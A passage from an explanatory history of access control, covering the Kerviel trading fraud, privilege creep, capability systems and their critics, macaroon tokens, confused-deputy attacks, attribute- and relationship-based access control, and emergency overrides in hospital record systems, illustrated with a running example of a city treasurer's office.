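Only the provisions involved a permission that a trader shouldn't have had. Trading assistants normally entered them, but the software did not stop traders from doing so, so Kerviel could use his current log-in and didn't need an old one. The inspectors found no case in which he had used another employee's identity without that person's knowledge. His trading assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, as well as seven provisions of more than €50 million each. The inspectors could not question the assistant because a criminal investigation was under way, and they left the question of collusion to the courts.

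This doesn't prove that Kerviel had no leftover permissions. The bank was investigating itself, and PwC, which advised its board, relied on the inspectors' findings. PwC (2008) stated that it had neither investigated the fraud independently nor audited the bank's IT security. InfoQ's *Architecture of a 7b loss* (2008) reports that PwC recommended biometric checks for the most sensitive applications, so it did have some concerns about log-ins. But the methods the inspectors described would have worked without any leftover permissions.

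A review for leftover access rights would probably have missed the permission to enter provisions. Traders generally had it, so comparing Kerviel with his colleagues would have revealed nothing unusual, and role mining would have made it part of the trader's role. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether traders should be able to enter provisions at all. Kerviel may also have learned in his earlier job how the bank checked its traders, and removing his old permissions would not have removed that knowledge.

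The inspectors put much of the blame on supervision. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. In the meantime, the most senior trader on the desk formally approved most of the monthly results without any effective control, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main account. By the end of that month he had built up a position of €5.5 billion. While the manager's post was empty, part of its authority had passed to one of the people the manager was supposed to check.

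The new manager did not examine his traders' positions in detail and told the inspectors he had trusted them to answer questions. Schaad and Moffett had noticed similar trust at the Dresdner branch. When an adviser offered a loan on unusual terms, his superior had to approve it with a mouse click. But staff said advisers offered only what they knew their superior would accept, and superiors usually relied on their advisers' judgement. This trust saves time when everyone is honest, but it means the second person adds little protection.

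Kerviel's superiors also missed several warnings. For example, he avoided taking holidays, and the head of his division formally raised this with him four times. If the bank had insisted that he take time off, a colleague would have had to look after his positions and might have asked what they were.

### What the remedies do

Automatic removal works best for a person's main job. At Dresdner Bank, a change in the personnel records ended the old role overnight. Kern and colleagues described a European bank with about 70,000 users that also assigned and withdrew its main roles automatically. Administrators there still handled additional roles by hand, so a permission that Baker received to cover for Adams would stay until someone removed it. Both studies show that large banks could run such systems, but neither counted unused permissions before and after the system was introduced, so they do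 not show how much excess access the systems prevented.

Automatic removal also gives new power to whoever edits the personnel records. If the system makes Diaz treasurer because of a field in her record, anyone who can change that field can appoint a treasurer. Kern and colleagues therefore considered it very important to control who could change such fields.

Recertification asks employees or their managers to confirm that each permission is still necessary. Sinclair and colleagues watched an investment bank do this for the applications covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, a US law on company accounts. Employees first reviewed their own access and together gave up 15% of their access to applications. This was more than staff had expected, but the employees knew that their managers would review them next. By the end, the bank had cut the permissions of most employees by 30 to 50%.

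Not all of this was excess, because many employees lost access they needed. Some permissions had unclear descriptions or none at all. Some people didn't know that the green button on their screen opened the application named on the form. Some applications didn't work without access to another, and nobody had written this down. Managers had to judge up to thousands of permissions, often from the same poor descriptions. Some business units hardly took part, and the security staff couldn't tell how much safer the bank had become. One staff member said that cutting Alice's permissions twice as much as Bob's did not mean that her risk had fallen twice as much.

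The results also went out of date quickly. The bank could finish the review only by working from a snapshot of its permissions, which it updated a few times. During a few months of the review, one group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks.

Expiry removes forgotten permissions automatically. If Adams's access to the ledger ends after a year unless renewed, she has to ask for it again, and someone has to consider whether the parks department needs it. The FUB allowed for this in 1999, with fields on its administration screen for the start and end dates of a person's rights. In Schaad and colleagues' printed example, the rights begin on 11 January 1999 and the end date is blank. They didn't report how often administrators set an end date, so the study doesn't show whether expiry reduced privilege creep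 at the bank.

An expiry date works well for a treasurer with a fixed term, because the city knows the end date when she takes office. A date for Baker, who is covering for Adams while Adams is ill, is harder to choose. If it is too early, nobody can approve payments until an administrator extends it, and if it is too late, Baker can still approve them after Adams returns.

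## 2003 to 2015: objections to capabilities and the replies

Adams would not have to guess an end date for Baker's cover if she could hand over her access when she fell ill and switch it off when she returned. Capability systems had offered a way to do this since the 1970s, but many researchers believed that nobody could withdraw a capability after giving it away. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) called this belief one of three common mistakes. The other two were that capabilities are just access lists seen from the other side, and that a capability system can't stop a program from passing its access to others. Miller and Shapiro had both worked on capability systems, and they wrote as advocates.

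### More than rows of a table

Capabilities and access lists can seem equivalent because they record the same access matrix, one by rows and the other by columns. Miller and colleagues replied that the matrix leaves out how rights change, a point Shapiro repeated in his 2004 talk. Two systems that start with the same matrix can end up with quite different rights.

Access lists require a program to refer to a file by a separate name, such as a path that anyone can type, whereas capabilities leave no separate name for Hardy's customer to type.

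An access list must also name whoever is on it. An administrator can keep up with the names of employees, but not with all the programs a computer starts and stops each day, so access-list systems usually list user accounts and let every program run with all the rights of the account. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own rights. Someone who can edit an access list can also usually change everyone's rights on it, while the holder of capabilities manages only her own.

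Only the difference about file names follows from the logic of the two designs. Miller and colleagues based the other two differences on the systems they knew, and they acknowledged that nothing in the matrix prevents an access list from naming individual running programs.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, a paper from the same year, compared two Unix commands that both copy a file:

> cp foo.txt bar.txt
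>
> cat < foo.txt > bar.txt

The first command gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In the second command, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens both files and passes them to the copying program, which needs access to nothing else. A launcher could have opened the debugging file for Hardy's compiler in the same way. Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's rights, but it could take those rights away from the second without breaking this command.

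Miller and colleagues used the term ambient authority for authority that a program uses without selecting it, as Hardy's compiler did with its licence. They compared it to a door that opens by itself when it recognises the person walking up.

### How one object gets a reference to another

Miller and colleagues blamed much of the confusion on the comparison between capabilities and keys. A person can copy a key and give it to anybody, but in most capability systems that have been built, a holder can pass a capability only to someone she can already reach. This design is now called the object-capability model.

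In this model, programs, files and devices are all objects, and one object can affect another only by sending it a message. The sender needs a reference to the receiver, and this reference is the capability. An object can get a reference to another object in four ways:

- It had the reference when the system started (initial conditions).
- It created the other object, which gave it the only reference to the new object (parenthood).
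- Its creator gave it the reference when creating it (endowment).
- A third object that had references to both sent it the reference in a message (introduction).

Adams can therefore give Baker access to the ledger only if she has references to both the ledger and Baker. If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, nothing that happens inside the system can connect them later.

### Confining a program

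The claim that capabilities can't confine a program goes back largely to a 1984 argument by Boebert about military secrecy. Under the usual rules, a program may read only material at or below its own clearance, and may write only at or above it, so secrets never move down. Boebert imagined a program with low clearance and one with high clearance, an area of memory at each level, and an official who hands out capabilities that follow the rules. The programs can still leak a secret in three steps:

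1. The low program writes its capability for writing to the low memory into the low memory itself.
2. The high program, which may read the low memory, picks up the capability.
3. The high program reads a secret and uses the capability to write it into the low memory.

This works in systems where a capability is a string of bits that a program can store like any other data, such as the Amoeba operating system. Miller and colleagues replied that most capability systems keep capabilities apart from data, as the earliest machines did. The official can then let the high program read data from the low memory but not capabilities, and step 2 fails. Shapiro and a colleague had published a formal proof in 2000 that systems with separate controls for data and capabilities can enforce the rules. Miller and Shapiro also quote Boebert, who later called his paper "no more than an offhand remark".

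They explained how to confine a program from an untrusted supplier. Suppose the city buys a payroll program and worries that it will send salary data to the company that wrote it. The company delivers the program inside a factory, an object that stores the program's code and no references to anything else. The city uses the factory to start a new copy and gives that copy all its references, so the copy can reach only what the city has connected it to. The city has to trust the factory's code, which is short, but not the payroll program.

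Miller and Shapiro stated two limits of this method. It covers only communication through the system's official channels, so a program might still leak data through a hidden signal, such as the timing of its work. It also works only for a program that the city starts itself. If the company runs the payroll service on its own computers, the city can't tell what else the service is connected to.

### Switching access off

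Miller and colleagues conceded that nobody can take a capability away from its holder. Their reply to the third objection was that Adams can give Baker a capability for something other than the payment system. The method is Redell's intermediate object of 1974, which Saltzer and Schroeder had already reported:

1. Adams creates two linked objects, a forwarder F and a switch R. R has a reference to the payment system, and F passes every message it receives through R.
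2. She gives F to Baker and keeps R.
3. Baker sends "approve order 12" to F. The message reaches the payment system as though Baker had a direct reference.
4. When Adams returns, she tells R to stop, and R drops its reference. Baker still has F, but F no longer leads anywhere.

If Baker had passed F to a temporary worker, the worker's access would end at the same moment. The code takes about a dozen lines and can forward any kind of message, so a programmer can reuse it for other objects. It depends on the payment system never including a direct reference to itself in a reply.

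KeyKOS and EROS both used this method, with a shortcut that kept the extra step from slowing every request. According to Shapiro, EROS also gave each object and each capability for it a version number, and when the system raised the object's number, every older capability for it stopped working. A city could use this to close an account for everybody, but Adams couldn't use it to cut off Baker alone.

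### Permission and authority

While the forwarder is working, Baker's access is hard to describe in terms of the access matrix. Baker has no permission to use the payment system, only permission to send messages to F, and yet can approve payments.

The distinction between permission and authority covers this case. In Miller and Shapiro's version, a program's permissions depend only on the current arrangement of references. Its authority also depends on how the objects between it and its target behave. The same thing happens without special code if Adams reads a confidential report and sends Baker the text. Baker then has the authority to read the report but not the permission.

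The formal studies of the 1970s, including the one by Harrison and colleagues, assumed that a program might do anything its permissions allow. This assumption is sensible when considering an attacker, but it gives the wrong answer about F. It implies that F might one day hand Baker its direct reference to the payment system, so the system seems unable to revoke anything. Anyone who reads F's code can see that F never hands over the reference. Miller and Shapiro concluded that several published proofs of what capabilities can't do had left out programs written to control access.

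The same gap causes trouble for auditors. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that the list would omit Baker, whose access runs through F. By restricting Baker's access as she should, Adams would have made the list useless.

### The sceptics

In February 2015, members of a cryptography mailing list argued about whether capabilities work in practice. In *Do capabilities work?*, Peter Gutmann (2015) wrote that users want to make sure, for example, that only the payroll department and the employee can see the employee's pay. They don't ask for access lists or capabilities. He thought access lists expressed most such wishes better than capabilities, and that Unix and Windows use groups and permissions because this is the most practical method.

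Gutmann (2015), in a message headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, also attacked the 2003 paper. He argued that anyone who chooses examples carefully and proposes theoretical solutions can "demolish" any myth, and he imagined similar papers defending monorails and communism. His complaint that the solutions are theoretical is unfair to the replies on confinement and revocation, since KeyKOS had done both. But few people ever used KeyKOS, and neither side measured how well ordinary administrators manage with either method. Shapiro joked in his 2004 lecture that critics had conclusively discredited capabilities two or three times a decade since the 1960s.

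Nico Williams (2015), in the same exchange, objected that an auditor can read an access list but would have to examine the running state of whole systems to find every capability token. A record of past use would not tell the auditor what a holder might do next. Tony Arcieri (2015) replied that Williams was describing a straw man, a system with no confinement or revocation. Confinement helps by setting an outer limit on who could have access. But Chen, the auditor, would want a list of the people who can approve payments today, and Miller and Shapiro's own example shows why a capability system can't easily produce one.

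Jerry Leichter (2015) made the objection that matters most for offices. He took the rule that only people working in Area 51, a secret US air base, may use a certain file. Applied to the treasurer's office, the rule could mean three things:

- The people who worked in the office when someone wrote the rule may use the file.
- Anyone who works in the office when they try to open the file may use it.
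- Anyone who works in the office may use the file, and the system checks this again at every read and write.

Capabilities can handle the first meaning, since the city can give a token to each person on the current staff. Leichter thought the second was by far the most common, and it suits access lists because the system can check a person's membership when she requests access. A capability system would have to store the rule and keep adding and removing tokens as people came and went. Leichter described this as a hidden access list, with the capabilities serving as saved results of checking that list.

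Ben Laurie (2015) replied that capability systems normally handle the second meaning with a powerbox, a program that holds all the capabilities and decides on each request whether to grant one. They handle the third with a go-between that can look up the person's current status. Laurie answered Leichter's complaint that the result would resemble an access control list (ACL) with "Surprise! Policy that is defined as an ACL looks like ACLs." Laurie showed that capability systems can enforce rules about membership, but Leichter's point still holds because the right in these designs comes from the membership rule, and capabilities only deliver it.

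One reason capabilities had not spread further, according to another message in *Do capabilities work?* (2015), is that they are very hard to add to a system whose programs already rely on ambient authority.

### Macaroons

Websites are an example of such a system. After someone signs in, a site usually gives the browser a cookie, a token that the browser sends with each later request. Anyone who gets hold of the cookie can use all its authority. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a token that is almost as simple but lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, before passing it on.

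The design depends on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret key and a message into a short string of digits. Nobody can calculate the result without the key or recover the key from the result. The last hash in a chain acts as the token's seal.

Suppose the payment server has a secret key K. It makes a token for Adams with a random identifier N and the seal H(K, N). Adams wants Baker to handle only orders 100 to 500, so she adds that caveat and calculates a new seal, using the old seal as the key. Baker then wants a reporting program to read those orders without changing them, and does the same again:

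| Holder | What the token contains | Seal |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | N | s₀ = H(K, N) |
| Baker | N, "orders 100 to 500" | s₁ = H(s₀, "orders 100 to 500") |
| Reporting program | N, "orders 100 to 500", "read only" | s₂ = H(s₁, "read only") |

Each token contains only its own final seal. When the reporting program sends its token with a request, the server starts from K, calculates s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn, and checks that s₂ matches the seal in the token. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats. Neither Adams nor Baker had to contact the server to create the weaker tokens.

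The reporting program can't remove "read only", because a token with just the first caveat needs the seal s₁, which the program can't compute from s₂. To remove "orders 100 to 500", it would need H(s₀, "read only"), which requires s₀. It could add a caveat such as "orders 1 to 1,000", but this wouldn't widen its access, because the server requires every caveat to hold. Baker still has s₁ and can use the less restricted token, so the second caveat restricts only the program and anyone the program passes its token to.

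A caveat can also require proof from somebody else. Suppose Adams wants Baker's token to work only while the personnel office confirms that Baker is on the finance staff. She creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The personnel office can decrypt the first, which also contains the condition to check. The payment server can decrypt the second because Adams encrypted it with the token's current seal, which the server can calculate. Baker sends the first copy to the personnel office, which issues a second token sealed with the new key if the condition is true. This token might last only a few minutes. Baker ties it to the first token so that a dishonest website can't reuse it elsewhere, then sends both to the payment server. The server needs no arrangement with the personnel office.

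Birgisson and colleagues acknowledged that only the server that made a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K, and anyone who has K can forge tokens. They also wrote that macaroons' only real advantages over earlier systems of signed certificates are that they are efficient and easy to adopt. Adoption has still been patchy. In a 2024 talk on macaroons, Madden listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them and described the main software library as quirky and not widely liked.

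### Where capabilities are in use

Most people who use capabilities today do so without knowing it, through the file connections that Unix programs pass to one another. A few systems go further:

- seL4 is a small operating-system kernel in which programs reach memory and one another through capabilities. Its developers have mathematically proved that the code follows its specification. It belongs to the L4 family of kernels, which, as Shapiro reported in 2004, was about to adopt capabilities.
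- Capsicum adds capabilities to Unix and is part of the FreeBSD operating system. A program opens what it needs and then switches to a mode in which it can't open anything else by name. Its designers reported that they had isolated parts of the Chromium browser with about 100 lines of code, and that the new system calls were only a few percent slower than the ordinary ones.
- CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues, in *CHERI* (2015), extended a conventional processor design so that capabilities protect small areas of memory, and described how software could build object capabilities on top. The chip designer Arm has made a prototype, but ordinary laptops and phones still don't have such processors.

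All three systems mainly limit what a program can do if it is faulty or an attacker takes it over. None of them determines who the city's treasurer is, so an organisation that uses them still needs a list of staff or roles.

### Confused deputies in browsers and phones

Other systems kept ambient authority, and Hardy's problem kept recurring. Miller and colleagues noted in 2003 that it was common on the web. Suppose Diaz has signed in to the city's payment website and then opens an unrelated page with a hidden form that orders a payment. Her browser sends the form to the payment site with her cookie attached, so the site receives what looks like a valid order from the treasurer. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. The browser is the deputy, because it uses the authority of Diaz's cookie to carry out the hostile page's instruction.

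As a common defence, the site puts a secret random value in its own forms and refuses any form without it. The hostile page can't guess this value, so the value works like a small capability for that one form. Browsers now also leave cookies out of many requests that start on another site.

The problem arises on phones when one app can ask another to do something. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied Android, where users had to approve an app's permissions when they installed it. They examined 872 apps: the 16 that came with the system, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted 320 of these (37%) as at risk because they had a significant permission and a part running in the background that any other app could contact.

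An app at risk doesn't necessarily have a flaw, so the team looked for real attacks on the system apps, 11 of which were at risk. They found 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of them. For example, any app could make the Settings app turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off by sending it the right message, though doing so directly would have required permissions that the user had to approve. Any app could also make the Desk Clock sound an alarm that rang and vibrated until the user shut the clock down. The search probably missed some flaws, because the team's software could not follow every path through the code.

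Felt and colleagues did not expect app developers to solve this, since the harm falls on the phone's owner, not the careless app. Of 50 apps they examined by hand, only one checked who was contacting it before acting. They proposed changing the operating system so that an app that receives a message from a less privileged app loses the permissions the sender lacks. The change stopped all the attacks they had found.

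The change can also take away rights a program needs. Under the same rule, Hardy's compiler would have lost its right to the SYSX directory as soon as a customer ran it, which would have saved the billing records but also stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. Felt and colleagues expected most apps to need few changes and some to have to ask for more permissions. In the treasurer's office, the rule would stop Baker from charging the payroll account by typing its number, as long as the system records which accounts Baker may charge.

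### Building an office from capabilities

In a pure capability system, Adams can approve payments because she has a reference, whether or not anyone appointed her. The city therefore has to make sure that she gets the reference when her appointment begins and that it stops working when the appointment ends. It could use Redell's forwarder for the second step.

Suppose the city creates an object called the office, which has references to the ledger, the payment orders and the budget files. A second object, the appointments desk, has the only reference to the office and never gives it out. The registrar, who records appointments, has a reference to the desk and can send it the messages "appoint" and "dismiss". The succession then works like this:

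1. The registrar appoints Adams. The desk creates a forwarder to the office, sends it to her and keeps the switch.
2. Adams approves payments through her forwarder. When she falls ill, she makes a second forwarder that leads to hers, and gives it to Baker.
3. On Friday at five, the registrar dismisses Adams and the desk turns off her switch. Her forwarder stops working, and so does Baker's, which ran through it.
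4. On Monday, the registrar appoints Diaz, and the desk sends her a new forwarder to the same office. The budget files are where Adams left them.

Adams doesn't have to return anything, and nobody has to search for copies. Diaz receives exactly what the office has, unlike the new bank employees who received copies of a colleague's accumulated permissions. Any help Adams arranged through her own forwarder ends with her term, which removes one source of privilege creep.

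But some arrangements should not end with her term. Baker's right to prepare payment orders belongs to Baker's own job, so it has to come from the desk, not from Adams. Files are harder. Under the rule of parenthood, whoever creates a file gets the only reference to it. If Adams writes next year's budget in her own file and never puts a reference in the office, Diaz can't reach it, and there is no access list for an administrator to change. The city would have to provide software that creates official files inside the office from the start.

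The registrar has no permission to approve payments but, like the personnel officer under ARBAC97, has the authority to cause them by choosing the treasurer. The desk also accepts instructions from anyone else who has a reference to it, so the city still has to ask who holds the right reference, but now about the registrar instead of the treasurer.

With macaroons, the payment server could instead issue a single token for the treasurer's office, with a caveat that the city's register must confirm that the person using it is the current treasurer. The office could keep this token in a shared folder, because a copy is useless to anyone the register doesn't confirm. If each confirmation lasts five minutes, Adams loses her access five minutes after her last one, and Diaz can use the same token on Monday. The countersigning server of 1992 worked similarly. In the macaroon design, though, possession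 of the token no longer determines who is treasurer, because the register has to identify the person asking and look her up, as with an access list.

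## 2003 to 2019: attributes and circumstances in place of fixed roles

A payment server that looks Diaz up in the city's register can check more than her title. The city may want her to approve payments only for the finance department, only up to $10,000 and only during office hours. A role in the 2004 standard cannot express these limits, because it either contains the permission to approve payments or does not.

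An administrator can imitate some of them by creating more roles. Suppose Diaz's permissions depend on three yes-or-no conditions: whether it is office hours, whether she is using a computer in city hall, and whether she has completed this year's fraud training. These conditions have eight combinations, and if each requires different permissions, the city needs eight versions of the treasurer's role. With *n* conditions the number can reach 2ⁿ, so ten conditions can require 1,024 roles. An administrator or a program would also have to move Diaz into a different role at six o'clock every evening.

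Roles multiply even faster when limits depend on the object. *RABAC* (2012) gives the example of a hospital where doctors may see only their own patients' records. Under the standard model, the hospital needs a separate doctor role for each patient, although these roles have mostly the same permissions. Attribute-based access control avoids this by generalizing Dresdner Bank's workaround of treating the branch as a fact about the employee.

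### Rules over facts

Attribute-based access control decides each request by applying a rule to facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. According to Route Fifty (2013), a news site for local government, the scheme first appeared in outline in 2003, in XACML, a language for writing access rules. It had no formal definition, so developers built products without common requirements. NIST supplied a definition in 2014, more than two years after a council of US federal technology officers recommended the method to government agencies.

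That definition is in Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "office = treasurer" or "amount = 8,400". Administrators assign attributes to requesters and objects. The system has to detect circumstances, such as the time or the current threat level, because nobody assigns them. The action comes from a fixed list. Access lists and roles are then special cases in which the system tests the requester's identity or role, respectively.

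The city could write the treasurer's payment limit like this:

> Permit the request if the action is "approve", the object is a payment order, the requester's office is "treasurer", the order belongs to the requester's department, the amount is at most $10,000, and the time is between 8:00 and 18:00 on a working day.

The rule doesn't mention Diaz or any particular order. When she succeeds Adams, the registrar changes the office recorded for each of them without changing the rule. Hu and colleagues count this as one of the main benefits, since whoever writes a rule doesn't need to know who will make requests under it.

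Kuhn, Coyne and Weil point out in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010) that *n* attributes may require up to 2ⁿ rules, the same worst case as for roles. In practice the city writes only the rules it wants, and a single rule can cover six conditions that must all hold. The city also doesn't have to update anyone's role membership at six o'clock.

### Following one payment order

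Hu and colleagues divide the checker into four parts, which can run on different machines. Suppose that at 10:15 on a Tuesday, Diaz asks to approve order 12, an $8,400 payment to a gravel supplier for the finance department's car park.

1. Some weeks earlier, the city's finance staff wrote the rule, tested it and stored it, using the *policy administration point*.
2. Diaz clicks "approve". The *policy enforcement point*, which sits in front of the payment system, holds her request and asks for a decision.
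3. The *policy information point* fetches the facts. The personnel database lists Diaz as treasurer in the finance department, and the order's record contains the amount and the department.
4. The *policy decision point* compares these facts and the time with the rule, and returns "permit".
5. The enforcement point lets the approval through. If the answer had been "deny", it would have stopped the request there.

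Several applications can share one decision point, so the city doesn't have to program the same limit into each of them. But a simple request may now need data from several databases, and designers often fetch that data in advance to save time. Doing so brings back the danger that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in remembering the results of earlier checks. If the decision point uses a copy of the personnel database from last Friday morning, it will still treat Adams as the treasurer on Monday.

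### When two rules disagree

The city council now adds a rule that denies any payment to a supplier whose contract has expired. If the gravel supplier's contract expired last month, the payment limit permits order 12 but the contract rule denies it. The decision point needs a further rule, which Hu and colleagues call a metapolicy, to settle such conflicts.

XACML offers several ready-made methods. Under "deny overrides", a single denial defeats any number of permits, and under "permit overrides", a single permit defeats any number of denials. "First applicable" uses the first rule in the list that fits the request. For three orders, all from the finance department and all during office hours, the results are:

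| Order | Payment limit | Contract rule | Deny overrides | Permit overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,400, contract current | permit | no result | permit | permit |
| $8,400, contract expired | permit | deny | deny | permit |
| $25,000, contract current | no result | no result | no result | no result |

Under "first applicable", the second order succeeds if the payment limit comes first in the list and fails if the contract rule does. The third order shows that the payment limit permits small payments but doesn't forbid large ones. The enforcement point therefore needs a default for requests that no rule covers, and for payments that default should be refusal.

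Whoever chooses the method has a good deal of power. An administrator who switches the city from "deny overrides" to "permit overrides" cancels the council's ban for every payment under $10,000, without editing either rule. Hu and colleagues recommend that local offices not loosen rules set higher up, and that the stricter rule apply when two organisations share an object.

### The price of flexibility

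Unlike a role system, an attribute system gives Chen no ready list of who can approve payments. Hu and colleagues call this kind of review a "before the fact audit" and warn that it may require simulating the request for every known person in the organisation. Even then, Chen would learn only who could approve a particular order at a particular time. Kuhn and colleagues add that finding one employee's permissions may require running a large set of rules in exactly the order the system uses, which can make it impossible to determine how much risk a given job carries. NIST's web page *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) and Role Based Security* describes attribute-based control as "easy to set up but complex to manage".

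A decision can also be wrong because the facts behind it are wrong. With an access list, the city has to trust the person who edits the list, but with attributes it has to trust everyone who supplies a fact, including the personnel office that records who is treasurer and the clerk who enters each order. If Baker can change an order's department after Diaz has refused it, Baker can influence the next decision without changing the rules. Hu and colleagues say that requesters must not be able to alter an object's attributes to get the answer they want, and suggest giving each fact a score for its source, freshness and accuracy, which a rule could take into account.

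A rule can give the wrong result even when its facts are accurate. A "director of operations" may run a whole organisation or one branch of its computer department, so a rule that checks the title but not the organisation can admit the wrong person. Baker can also get around the payment limit by splitting a $25,000 invoice into three orders of about $8,333, because the rule applies to each order separately. To prevent this, the city would have to add a fact such as the total paid to that supplier this month.

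The guide warns that attribute-based control may cost more than it is worth in the long run, and that it will inevitably refuse access to some people who need it for critical work. It gives no figures, and its stated purpose was to help agencies implement the method, not to compare it with the alternatives.

### Combining roles with attributes

By 2010, according to the same NIST page, most users in organisations with at least 500 people worked under role systems, so few organisations could start afresh. Kuhn and colleagues described three ways to add attributes to roles:

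- Dynamic roles. The system uses attributes to choose the person's role. Diaz has the treasurer's role during office hours and a general staff role in the evening. The roles themselves work as before.
- Attribute-centric. The role is just the name of one more attribute, like "office = treasurer" in the payment rule, and carries no permissions of its own.
- Role-centric. The role supplies a set of permissions, and rules over attributes can only take some of them away. If *P* is the set that the active roles allow and *R* the set that the rules allow, the person gets *P* ∩ *R*.

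The attribute-centric design keeps the flexibility but also the auditing problem. The role-centric design is better for Chen, who can read the treasurer's role and know that Diaz can never do more than it allows, whatever the time or the amount. But a rule can't grant anything beyond the role, so if Baker has to approve a payment while Diaz is ill, someone must first give Baker another role. *RABAC* later formalized the role-centric design, with filters that remove permissions from a session.

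Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the reduction with ten yes-or-no attributes. Four are fairly stable, such as a person's position or office location, and six change often, such as the time of day. Using only roles or only rules could require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Using roles for the stable attributes and rules for the others takes at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. The reduction depends on every role sharing the same 64 rules. If each role needs its own 64, the total is again 16 × 64 = 1,024 rules. The approach therefore suits an organisation whose limits apply to everyone, such as a ban on evening payments, better than one where each job has its own exceptions.

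### Relationships

"Own patients only" depends on the link between a particular doctor and a particular record. The payment rule checks a simple link of this kind when it compares the requester's department with the order's. Some links take several steps to trace. For example, a person may be allowed to edit a file because she holds an office that can edit the folder containing it.

Relationship-based access control stores such links directly and decides requests by following them. NIST lists work on supporting relationships within role systems from 1999, but the best-known example is the system Google uses for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Zanzibar*. (One of them, Mike Burrows, had also worked on the 1993 calculus in which Adams speaks for the Treasurer.) Each stored link connects an object, a relation and a user, and the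 "user" can be everyone who has some relation to another object. In slightly simplified form, the treasurer's office could store:

> office:treasurer # holder @ Diaz
>
> folder:budget # editor @ office:treasurer # holder
>
> file:next-year # parent @ folder:budget

A general rule also lets anyone who may edit a folder edit the files in it. When Diaz tries to edit next year's budget, the checker traces the file to its folder, the folder to the holder of the treasurer's office, and that holder to Diaz. The city replaces Adams by changing the first line. The city can also see what the office may do without knowing who holds it.

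Zanzibar handles trillions of access lists and millions of requests a second, so it keeps copies of its data around the world, which may be slightly out of date. If the city removes Adams from the budget folder and Diaz then adds confidential figures, a check against an old copy of the links could let Adams see them. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a token when someone saves new content, and later checks on that content must use data at least as recent as the token. Adams might still briefly see the old version, but not the new figures.

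Stored links do not handle changing circumstances well, because an amount or a time of day isn't a lasting relation between a person and an object. The payment program would therefore have to check the $10,000 limit itself.

### Overriding the rule in an emergency

Wrongly refusing access to a record can be fatal in a hospital. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have no recorded link to that patient but need to know about allergies at once. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that clinicians must be able to bypass access control in a crisis. Many hospitals therefore have an override, often called "breaking the glass", which lets the doctor open the record and logs the access for later review. In Norway, *Fact sheet 14*, part of the health sector's security guidance,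 lets staff grant themselves this access if they document why, and the organisation has to follow up each case as a departure from normal procedure.

The arrangement depends on overrides being rare. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions, and the log was too large to audit. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated two scenarios in an invented hospital and similarly concluded that checking every override at a large hospital is not feasible, and that checking even a few percent is a very large job. If staff override the rules 20,000 times a month, for example, and each review takes six minutes, the reviews take 2,000 hours a month, or the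 full-time work of about a dozen people.

One would expect frequent overrides if the rules didn't match the way people worked, and most of the accesses may have been for ordinary treatment, so the logs don't show that staff were prying. But a doctor who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity leaves the same kind of entry as one who is treating a patient, and thousands of harmless entries make the improper one harder to find. Staff who have to override the system every day may also stop thinking about whether they should.

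One remedy is to turn the common exceptions into rules. Since 2001, Norway has required hospitals to base access to records on decisions about care, so a decision to examine or treat a patient opens the record to the staff involved. The simulation found that this would probably make auditing easier and save staff the time they spend unblocking records, though a simulation is weak evidence about a real hospital. Rostad's thesis, which drew on logs, workshops, interviews and observation, also concluded that access should follow the process of care. The Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires based its access rules on a qualitative study, and Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, then analysed the log of cases in which users hadn't met them. Analysing an override log in this way helps an organisation find out which rules are wrong.

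The treasurer's office could have an override too. If wages are due and Diaz is unreachable, Baker could approve the payroll, give a reason and face a review afterwards. The city would do well to hold any less urgent payment for a day, like the delay Saltzer and Schroeder suggested for changes to access lists, because Chen may not be able to recover the money once it has gone.

### The purpose of a request

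Suppose Diaz's kitchen builder also repairs city buildings and has a current contract. At 10:15 on a Tuesday, Diaz approves an $8,400 payment to him for work on her own kitchen, charged to the finance department. Every fact used in the payment rule is the same as it was for the gravel payment, so the decision point must return the same answer.

The city can make this harder by requiring more facts. *A role and context based security model* (Beresnevichiene, 2003) aims to ensure that people use their roles' permissions only for the organisation's present business needs. It makes a role's permission available only when a task in progress calls for it. Under this model, Diaz could not approve the payment unless the city had ordered building work and someone had recorded its completion. That would stop a payment with no city business behind it, and if Baker or the buildings department had to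 record the work, Diaz would need an accomplice.

But the system checks the record of a task, and Diaz may be able to create one. If she orders repairs to the staff canteen and sends the builder to her house, the payment still matches a recorded task. Asking her to state a purpose has the same weakness, because the only evidence for it is her own statement. Norwegian hospitals face this problem whenever a doctor types a reason for opening a record. The system can require a reason and even check it against the appointment book, but someone who knows the patient or has seen the canteen has to judge whether it is true.

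## Since 2011: taking on a role in cloud services

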